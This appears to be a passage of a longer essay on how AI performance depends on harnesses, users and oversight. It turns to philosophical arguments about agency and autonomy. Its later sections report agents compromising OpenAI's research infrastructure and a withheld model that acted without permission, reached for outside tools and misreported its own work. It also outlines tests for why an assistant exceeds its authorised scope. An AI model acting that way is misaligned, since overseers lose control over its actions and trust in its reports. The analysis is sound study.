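TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points, and moving Astra to the Provider Adapter adds another 37.2. Determining whether the Provider Adapter helps both models equally would also require Sol's score in it on the same games. OpenAI's figure of 38.3 per cent cannot be used as that score because it comes from the public games.

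Studies that run every model in every harness supply all four scores. Li and colleagues paired five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and also tested Claude and GPT in their makers' own harnesses. This gave 66 combinations in all. The hardest tasks were 63 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 4. Two of the models and two of the harnesses produced these results:

| | OpenHands | PI | Change from OpenHands to PI |
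|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | −27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | +11.1 |

Three quantities summarise the table:

- The *model effect* is the difference between the models' averages. Astra averages 54.8 per cent and Claude 43.7, so the effect is 11.1 points in Astra's favour.
- The *harness effect* is the difference between the harnesses' averages. OpenHands averages 53.2 per cent and PI 45.2, so the effect is 7.9 points in favour of OpenHands.
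- The *interaction* is the difference between the two changes in the last column: 11.1 − (−27.0) = 38.1 points.

If the interaction were zero, moving to PI would change both models' scores by the same amount. Here the interaction is larger than either average effect, so the averages are misleading. Moving to PI lowers scores by 7.9 points on average, but Claude's score falls by 27 points and Astra's rises by 11.

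An interaction between model and harness can change the gap between two models without changing their ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 3.2 per cent in OpenHands and 6.3 per cent in PI, while Astra's lead over it grew from 46 to 54 points. Astra comes first in both harnesses despite this interaction of about 8 points.

For four of the five models in the study, the best harness depended on the set of tasks. The exception, Kimi K3, always did best in a harness called openJiuwen. Astra never got its highest score in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

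### Why a harness suits one model better than another

Li and colleagues also read the records of matched runs and examined 192 cases where something went wrong in OpenHands or PI. In 180 of them, the model itself started the response. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use.

In one task from another set, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. In both PI and openJiuwen, it started an image editor with a command that never finished. PI puts no time limit on commands unless the model sets one, so the run waited until the 40-minute deadline and failed. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported this to the model, which then identified the missing instruction to quit. That run succeeded in 11 minutes. The success was partly luck, because the stuck command had already saved the image.

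Astra set its own time limits on 56 to 67 per cent of its commands in PI, which may help explain why it works well with this sparse harness. If so, a harness that adds a time limit to every command would help Kimi more than Astra.

Training can also produce such differences. Liu and Han cite a study in which models given extra training on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Models without this training varied much less.

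### Harness effects and chance

A model's outputs vary from run to run, so two harnesses may score differently even if neither is better. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure this variation.

Liu and Han did measure it. They ran seven models in three harnesses on software repairs, using 45 hard tasks for all seven and 447 others for four of them. They also repeated many runs with nothing changed. On the hard tasks, these were the median shares of outcomes that changed from pass to fail or the reverse:

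| What changed between two runs | Share of outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. No harness was consistently best, even though they differed greatly in size. Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800 and provides a single tool for running commands. On the larger set of tasks, their pass rates differed by only 0.2 points on average. Costs sometimes differed more. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in successful repairs.

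*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern with three harnesses and two models on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

Liu and Han still found differences that depended on which harness was paired with which model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

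These results cast doubt on part of the Terminal-Bench table. Claude's lead over Astra in OpenHands is only five tasks out of 63. If reruns changed outcomes as often as in Liu and Han's study, each rerun would change about eight, so chance could account for the lead. The interaction between model and harness amounts to 24 tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance. The evidence that the two models respond differently to the harnesses is therefore stronger than the evidence that their ranking reverses.

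The type of task may explain why the harness mattered so much on ARC-AGI-3 and so little in most of Liu and Han's comparisons. A coding agent that loses its earlier reasoning can reread the files and rerun the tests. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player's only record of what it has learned about the rules is its history, notes and reasoning, so losing part of that record hurts performance more.

### How far a harness can lift a model

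In 2024, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. According to *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), their work showed that the interface between a model and a computer can substantially affect how many faults the model repairs. The much smaller mini-SWE-agent is now competitive, which suggests that current models need less elaborate software for this work.

A harness cannot make up for every weakness in a model. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 3.2 and 9.5 per cent in the four harnesses, while Astra never scored below 49.2. On easier terminal tasks, however, DeepSeek scored 62.6 per cent in its best harness and Astra 61.0 in its worst. A suitable harness can therefore close a small gap between models, but it did not come close to closing the large gap on Terminal-Bench 4. Scores on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam also varied more between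 models than between harnesses. Liu and Han report a span of 4.9 points when five harnesses ran one model, and 16.8 points when twelve models ran in one harness.

There is also some evidence that stronger models depend less on the harness. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study, Harness-Bench, which found that the harness affected weaker models more. In Liu and Han's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every harness. Removing either the file-editing tools or the tool for running commands from Claude Code changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one task.

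But the same Claude Opus 5 lost 27 points when Li and colleagues moved it from OpenHands to PI. Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, gained at least 35 points from the Provider Adapter at every setting. So even a strong model can depend on its harness. A capable model can often replace a missing tool, for example by editing a file with a command. It has fewer ways to recover information the harness has discarded or to respond to a failure the harness never reports.

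### What a reversal shows about intelligence

If a model's score changes by more than chance would explain while the weights and tasks stay the same, its performance depends causally on the harness. Barack and Jaegle attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context, and they think the best context for a task depends on the agent. Their view therefore predicts reversed rankings as well as this dependence, and the large interactions between models and harnesses also fit it.

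*Pairing Matters* (2026) compares three coding models in six harnesses and gives another reason to doubt that one number can rank all systems. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one harness but only 5 in all six, while GLM-4.7-F solved 62 in at least one and 15 in all six. Which of the two ranks higher depends on whether one counts the tasks a model solves in at least one harness or those it solves in all six.

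These results are compatible with the view that intelligence belongs to the individual system. A right-handed tailor may cut better than a left-handed one with right-handed scissors and worse with left-handed scissors. The ranking depends on the scissors, but handedness is still a trait of each tailor and helps predict how well she will cut with either pair. Similarly, Astra's tendency to set time limits comes from its weights and helps predict which harnesses will suit it. Reversals in ranking are therefore evidence against a single ranking that holds in every context, but not against the idea that each system has its own abilities.

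They also do not show that the tools and software are part of the intelligence itself, since losing something that only supports it causally, such as electricity, can lower a score just as much.

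## How performance changes with the people who use the system

The programmer who wants her login page repaired contributes to the result in five ways. She sets the goal, puts it into words, and supplies facts that are not in the code, for example that only customers with old accounts are complaining. She may correct the assistant when it goes wrong, and she decides when the repair is good enough. If she forgets to mention the old accounts, the same model in the same harness may look for the fault in the wrong place.

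Three studies have measured parts of users' contribution to performance. They all tested models from before 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The ways people helped or hindered those models are more likely to still apply.

### Asking a chatbot for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant read one or two of them, chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that might be the cause. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet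 search or their own knowledge.

The researchers compared the chosen actions with the three doctors' unanimous answers, and the conditions with lists drawn up by four other doctors. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In a further test, a language model played the patient and consulted one of the three models in a conversation.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
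|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing an action. They did worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. Models given the whole scenario named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but they mentioned one in only 66 to 73 per cent of their conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

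People also often left the right condition out of their final answer after a model had suggested it. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39 per cent were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

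The simulated patients did better than the people, so something about how people describe symptoms or use advice lowered their results. But the simulated patients also fell far short of 94.9 per cent, although each had the full scenario in its instructions. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from passing information through a conversation, whoever is asking.

Describing the models' best scores as those of the models "alone" is also a little misleading, because doctors had already chosen the facts for each scenario and written them down clearly, and researchers had framed the question. The trial really compares a model that gets its facts from doctors with one that gets them from members of the public.

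The participants were acting out a script, so the trial cannot show how people behave when they are frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether this will help real users. A chatbot that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, could recover some of the information users left out of their first messages. Users would still have to recognise the right suggestion, and better medical knowledge would solve that problem only if it made the list of suggestions shorter or more accurate.

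### A better model or better prompts

When a new model gives better results, some of the improvement may come from users changing how they write to it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they asked people to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by describing it to an image generator, and they analysed the results of 1,893 participants. Each participant used either DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Each made at least ten attempts, and the generator kept no memory of earlier ones.

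The researchers used a neural network that turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers, then scored each participant's image by how closely its list matched the target's. A perfect match scores 1. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a small gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer.

Jahani and colleagues then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. These are the gains over DALL-E 2 with the prompts people wrote for it:

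| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model gives an improvement of 0.0084, or 51 per cent of the total improvement, and switching to the new prompts accounts for the rest. Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the improvement came from the model and half from users adapting to it.

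The even split between model and prompts depends on which change comes first. If the old model gets the new prompts first, the gain is only 0.0020, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Changing the model then adds 0.0144, so the model seems to account for 88 per cent of the improvement. Someone who upgraded the model but kept the old prompts would still miss about half the improvement, as the even split implies. But longer prompts seem to help only when the model can follow them, so models and users interact, as models and harnesses do, and the split does not measure the user's share of the performance.

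A third group used a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. The rewriting removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, and it received only the prompt, so it could not check its changes against the target picture. Only the participants could compare the target with the result, so they had to find and correct every error.

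That resulted partly from the experiment's design. A system that accepts pictures as well as text could compare its own image with the target and try again, much as the coding assistant runs the shop's tests. Participants would then do less of the work, though someone would still have to choose the target.

More recent data also suggest that users' wording matters. For its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) had its language model, Claude, answer questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025. The education level of the responses in these conversations tended to match that of the user's input. But a chemist who uses technical language is probably also asking a harder question, so this correlation does not show how rewording the same request would affect the response.

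### When people make the result worse

It might seem that a person and an AI system together should do at least as well as either of them separately, since the person can always ignore bad advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments to find out. They compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone, and expressed the difference as Hedges' *g*:

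*g* ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

On average, *g* was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score below about 59 per cent of the scores that the better one achieves alone.

The average obscures two opposite results. Combining people with an AI system improved performance when the people were better than the system, but made it worse when the system was better. Suppose, for example, that an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor working alone gets 70 right. She follows the system's advice for 80 patients and overrules it for 20. If the system was right about 14 of those 20, she turns 14 correct diagnoses into mistakes and can correct at most 6. If she corrects 4, the total is 90 − 14 + 4 = 80 correct diagnoses, which is more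 than she gets alone but fewer than the system gets alone.

Bean and colleagues' trial fits this pattern, as do two studies of doctors that they cite. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI system alone did better than the radiologists did either way. In the other, physicians with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and the model alone did best.

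If the pattern holds as AI systems improve, human intervention will lower the quality of work on more and more tasks. But Vaccaro and colleagues do not show that these systems can work without people altogether. An experimenter still has to set the task and decide what counts as doing it well before calculating a score. Even if the doctor in the example should not make the diagnosis, they could still be the right person to decide which patients need one.

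### How long systems can work unaided

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how well AI systems perform without human help during a task. METR, a research organisation that tests such systems, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes. In May 2026, METR put this horizon at at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

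According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1 (a value chosen only for easy arithmetic), the model completes 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 32-hour tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon can therefore still fail often on tasks that take a person half a day.

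The figure is a minimum because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are also limited to software, and their goals and scoring methods are set before the model starts.

AI agents depend more on people in ordinary work. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined jobs that the company's research staff had given to coding agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each job had succeeded, and OpenAI left out jobs where the outcome was uncertain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that these jobs "required" an intervention, which slightly overstates the finding, because a researcher may step in to save time or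 because she has changed her mind, even when the agent would have finished anyway.

METR's 16-hour figure and OpenAI's rate of intervention are compatible because they concern different models and tasks, and a company's research depends on facts that may be known only to its employees. Agents that fail to complete a job alone may also succeed with a little help.

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished without help:

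| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages are shares of all the jobs, whereas the September figure was a share of the successful ones. For example, if agents completed 35 of 100 jobs alone and another 40 with help, 53 per cent of the 75 successes would involve an intervention. The figures in the two reports therefore do not form a single trend.

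The success rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of jobs writing code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which jobs they delegate. If they learned to delegate what agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. Users would then be contributing to the improvement, as they did by writing longer prompts for DALL-E 3. Still, it is hard to attribute a doubling in seven months to better delegation alone, particularly since models are also completing longer tasks in METR's tests, where users don't choose the tasks.

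### Choosing the task and judging the result

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" is AL4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic did not find AL5 in any area it measured.

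The definition of AL4 includes human supervision, so the 26 per cent is not a share of work done without people. The figure is also Anthropic's estimate of its own progress, based on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

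People can supervise AI agents without watching each step. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. These checks are meant to catch dangerous behaviour and do not replace a colleague reading the finished work, but they show roughly how little of the activity people see as it happens.

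When AI speeds up production, human review can become the slowest part of the job. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Suppose a program takes four days to write and one day to check. If writing becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.4 days and the whole job takes 1.4. Checking grows from 20 to 71 per cent of the time, so progress depends more on the people who check the code, even though people do much less of the work.

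OpenAI's staff give a similar account of their own role. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says they consider AI worse than themselves at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. The company asked them where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that develops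 in conversation.

Agents already make some choices about what to work on. At OpenAI, they start other agents and give them parts of a job, though high-level planning was still a very small part of their output in August. They also do things nobody assigned. In July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

AI systems need less help during tasks than they used to, at least in software and AI research, while people still choose most of the tasks and decide what counts as success. These two facts may have different causes. An agent that needs a correction halfway through a job has reached a limit of its ability or of the information it received. OpenAI's leaders want to preserve human control, and they say that people set the company's research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. A company with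 that policy would keep those decisions for its staff even if its systems could make them equally well.

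## Whether dependence on others rules out agency

People wrote the text that the coding assistant learned from, built its tools and still choose most of its tasks. One might conclude that its intelligence really belongs to them, and that the assistant is not an agent. In steps, the argument is:

1. The assistant's intelligence depends on its surroundings and on other people.
2. What depends on others in this way is not the assistant's own.
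3. Only something whose intelligence is its own can be an agent.
4. So the assistant is not an agent.

The comparisons of harnesses and users support step 1, at least if the dependence is causal. One could question step 3, since a system that uses borrowed abilities might still be acting. The main problem is that step 2 covers every way of depending on others. It sounds right for a student who copies an essay, because the essay is no evidence of what she can do, but copying is only one kind of dependence.

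### Human abilities

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who worked in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a child's higher mental abilities begin as things she does with other people. A girl who can't finish a jigsaw alone may finish it when her father asks which pieces have a straight edge. Later she asks herself the same question aloud, and eventually silently.

Adults depend on others just as heavily. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Burke and Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha ate a fern called nardoo, which can be harmful without careful preparation. The explorers ate plenty of it but apparently skipped part of the procedure, and grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Henrich takes such cases to show that people survive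 mainly on knowledge that earlier generations built up, and that individual cleverness is a poor substitute.

In *Minds* (2010), the philosopher Kim Sterelny notes that some animals change their surroundings to suit themselves, as beavers do when they build dams. People do something similar, he says, when they make tools for thinking and assemble information that supports intelligent action. He regards extended minds like Otto's as the limiting case of such support, so a person can rely heavily on a library or a school without it being part of her mind.

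If step 2 were true, the girl's skill at jigsaws would not be her own, and neither would anyone's ability to reason in words. No human would then be an agent, so the argument proves too much.

A model keeps its weights after training ends, much as people keep their abilities after a teacher leaves, so lasting ability doesn't distinguish them. A defender could instead reply, drawing on Sterelny's work, that people help build the supports they rely on. The assistant does this only in a small way, by writing notes for later sessions. But a two-year-old still acts when she throws a toy across the room, even though she has contributed nothing to her language or to the toy's design.

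### Four versions of the argument

Someone arguing more carefully that dependence rules out agency would specify which kind of dependence does so. Dependence on training is a weak candidate, because people also learn most of their abilities from others. Some theories of agency require a history of learning.

Dependence on tools doesn't rule out agency either. A surgeon without instruments can do much less, but she is still an agent. The harness is also part of the assistant, though not part of the bare model.

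The assistant's need for electricity and servers doesn't rule out agency either, since a patient who depends on a ventilator can still decide whom to see. Enactivists object instead that the assistant's work does nothing to keep it in existence.

The version about goals is the strongest. A surgeon who borrows her instruments still operates for reasons of her own. If other people settle every end that a system pursues, its work may be only their way of getting something done, as drilling a hole is the carpenter's act and not the drill's. The argument then becomes:

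1. Developers and users supply all of the assistant's goals.
2. A goal that others supply is not the assistant's own.
3. Something with no goals of its own is an instrument and not an agent.
4. So the assistant is an instrument.

An accountant whose employer chooses all her tasks is not a counterexample, because she has a further goal, such as earning a living. But that goal also has outside sources, since she did not choose to need food and her parents probably taught her to value honest work. If step 2 applied to every goal with an outside source, it would again rule out human agents. So it must apply only to goals supplied in particular ways, which philosophers have examined closely in the debate about free will.

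### Manipulated people

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Compatibilists think that people could act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Harry Frankfurt, an influential compatibilist, held that a person acts freely when she acts on a desire that she wholeheartedly wants to act on. On his view, a smoker who hates her craving does not act freely when she gives in to it.

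The incompatibilist Derk Pereboom challenges such accounts with four cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement describes. In each of them a man commits a murder, and in each he meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for acting freely:

1. Scientists stimulate his brain electronically and so produce his decisions from moment to moment.
2. Scientists program him long beforehand with the psychology that will lead to the murder, and he then lives a seemingly normal life.
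3. Other people indoctrinate him rigorously throughout his childhood and youth.
4. He grows up normally in a universe where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks the man is clearly not responsible when scientists produce his every decision. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that the man who grows up normally is not responsible either. He argues that the best explanation for the man's lack of responsibility in all four cases is that his actions trace back entirely to things beyond his control.

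Alfred Mele, who takes no side on compatibilism, devised a case without any tampering. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, atom by atom, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, is healthy, self-controlled and good at deliberating. Thirty years later he judges that a certain act is best and performs it, as Diana planned. Someone who thinks Ernie isn't free because of how Diana made him must explain how he differs from other people in a deterministic universe, whose zygotes also had causes that settled what they would do.

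Frankfurt held that responsibility depends on how a person's mind is organised when she acts. He wrote in 2002 that a manipulator could therefore give someone a whole new character and the person would be responsible for acting on it, which others find hard to believe. He said that people are in any case "fashioned and sustained, after all, by circumstances over which we have no control".

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), defends a similar verdict on Ernie by starting with an ordinary couple. John and Mary have Ernie after their contraception fails, and nobody would think that this failure affects his responsibility thirty years later. Fischer then supposes that they wanted a child, and then that they conceived him at a chosen moment to bring about the act he later performs. Neither change seems to alter anything about Ernie. If the parents' plans are irrelevant, Diana's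 should be too. Fischer grants that someone who starts with Diana will be drawn to the opposite conclusion, and he calls the result a stalemate.

Mele also offers compatibilists a condition on how a person acquired their values. In one of his examples, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who developed her values in the usual way. Beth had different values until brainwashers gave her Ann's overnight. The two now have the same psychology, but Mele suggests that only Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, because Beth cannot shed her new values and got them by a process that bypassed her capacity to evaluate them. This condition does not exclude Ernie, since nothing bypassed his capacities as he grew up. Compatibilists who adopt it must therefore still say, with Frankfurt and Fischer, that a person designed in detail by someone else can be free.

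### Goals that come from training

If Frankfurt is right, a system can be an agent even if developers gave it its goals. It would need to have desires now, including desires about which of its desires to act on, and to endorse them wholeheartedly. No one has shown that the coding assistant meets these conditions. It may write that it is committed to helping programmers, but training on answers that people prefer could produce that sentence whether or not anything in the system corresponds to it. A better test would be whether its aims are stable. If one line in the prompt can replace the assistant's stated aims with contrary ones, and it then defends those equally well, it has little that resembles wholehearted commitment.

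Mele's condition is harder to apply because training has stages. A network usually starts with random weights, so, like Ernie or any baby, it has no capacity for evaluation that anyone could bypass. By the time developers reward it for finishing tasks, it has learned from text to write assessments of arguments and values. If that amounts to a capacity for critical evaluation, the later training largely bypasses it, much as the brainwashers bypass Beth's. The model's written assessment of the new goal doesn't affect how its weights change unless the reward happens to depend on it.

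Children also take on values before they can judge them, but can give some up later. A model with fixed weights can't unlearn a goal, although it may set the goal aside for the length of a conversation. On Mele's account, a system would have a better claim to its goals if it kept learning and its own assessments affected what it learned.

If Pereboom's argument works, it applies to people in a deterministic universe as much as to a trained model, because their goals also trace back to causes they did not control. Distinguishing people from AI systems by the origin of their goals therefore requires a historical condition such as Mele's, and whether an AI system meets that condition depends on the details of its training.

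Even then, the conclusion would be about autonomy or responsibility rather than agency. Mele assumes in the zygote case that Ernie deliberates and acts, and the dispute is over whether he does so freely. Beth, too, still acts after the brainwashing, since she writes her papers. The man whose decisions scientists produce from moment to moment is a less certain case, because he may not be deciding anything. But developers don't control a model in that way after training. Manipulation cases therefore give little support to step 3, the claim that something whose goals come from outside is a mere instrument. A minimal agent, such as a cat, can pursue goals it never had the chance to evaluate.

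### Self-government with other people

Other people can threaten self-government, as the manipulation cases suggest, but feminist philosophers have argued that this is only part of the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar distinguished five kinds of feminist criticism of the traditional ideal of autonomy, all of which reject its picture of a person who needs nobody. The accounts that replace that ideal are usually called "relational autonomy".

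In many of these accounts, relationships help cause autonomy. Annette Baier wrote that people are "heirs to other persons who formed and cared for them", and Jennifer Nedelsky argued that relationships with parents, teachers and friends enable people to be autonomous. In other accounts, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana argues that a medieval serf lacks autonomy, however clearly he thinks and however content he is, because his lord has power over the general course of his life. On her view, the serf could become autonomous through a change in his social conditions alone.

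Oshana's condition would be hard for the coding assistant to meet. The programmer can interrupt it, the provider can replace the model, and the developers decide what training it receives. But this condition is about control over a life as a whole, and serfs lack such control but are plainly agents.

Andrea Westlund's account fits the assistant's situation more closely. She starts from Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to whichever city suits his career and tends not to form interests of her own. The wife seems to defer to him wholeheartedly, so she counts as autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Westlund thinks she is not autonomous if her deference goes deep enough. In Westlund's view, an autonomous person holds herself answerable for her commitments when others question them.

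Being able to give reasons is not enough for autonomy. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, says that a woman who defers deeply to her husband may be quite good at answering objections and constructing arguments, but does not expect herself to do so. She treats a challenge to her way of life as if it were really addressed to her husband. A woman who defers just as much, but accepts that she owes others an answer and might be wrong, can be autonomous.

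On this account, a person's values need not have come from her. Westlund says that a person "domesticates" the processes that shaped her values when she holds herself answerable for those values, because they are then open to her review. The values may go unchallenged all her life, as long as she would respond to a challenge.

If a colleague asks the coding assistant why it stores passwords in a certain way, it can explain the advantages, but a deeply deferential person could do that too. If he asks why it should carry out the programmer's request and its only answer is that she asked, the assistant resembles Hill's character. To meet Westlund's condition, a machine would need commitments that persist between conversations, and it would have to treat fair criticism as something it owes an answer to. It would also have to change its conduct when it had no good answer, without giving way to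 every objection. A system that drops a correct repair as soon as a user objects is only deferring to someone else. To the extent that its explanations differ from what drives its behaviour, it is not answering for that behaviour.

Critics think Westlund's conditions for autonomy are too weak. The encyclopedia describes a student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards. She may be fully prepared to defend those standards, but they still seem to control her. In *Answerability*, Stoljar argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy, which also depends on external circumstances.

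Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, recommends asking people about their reasons before deciding that they lack autonomy, partly because it is disrespectful to overrule them without hearing them out. She warns, however, that this method may give too much weight to being articulate. Among humans, the main danger is that it disadvantages people who are inarticulate. But it could also make a language model seem more autonomous than it is, because producing articulate reasons is what it does best. A conversation with a model is therefore weak evidence that it holds itself to any commitments.

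Westlund's account, like most accounts of autonomy, requires more than minimal agency does. If even autonomy is partly social, then dependence on others doesn't disqualify a machine from having it.

### Acting outside the authorised scope

The argument about goals also assumes that people supply all of them, but AI systems sometimes do things nobody asked for. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says the model went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also less accurate than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. The news reports give no rates, so it is unclear how often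 any of this happened.

Suppose the programmer tells her coding assistant to change only the login page, and it also changes the settings of the customer database. There are at least three explanations. The assistant may have a goal of its own, such as gaining access to as many systems as it can. It may be pursuing the goal that training and the programmer gave it, a working login page, with too little regard for the limit she set. Or it may have made a mistake, for instance because the harness dropped her instruction from a summary of the conversation.

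A single incident will rarely show which explanation is right, but they predict different results when researchers vary the conditions:

| Change in conditions | A goal of its own | A trained goal carried too far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the limit clearly just before the action | It still oversteps when this serves its goal | It oversteps less, but still does so when the limit blocks the task | It mostly stops |
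| Make the task easy to finish within the limit | It still oversteps | It mostly stops | It still oversteps if the instruction is unclear |
| Give it many unrelated tasks | The unrequested actions serve the same end each time | They serve whichever task it has | They serve no consistent end and often spoil the work |
| Let it gain the suspected end by failing the task | It tends to fail the task | It finishes the task | It shows no steady preference |

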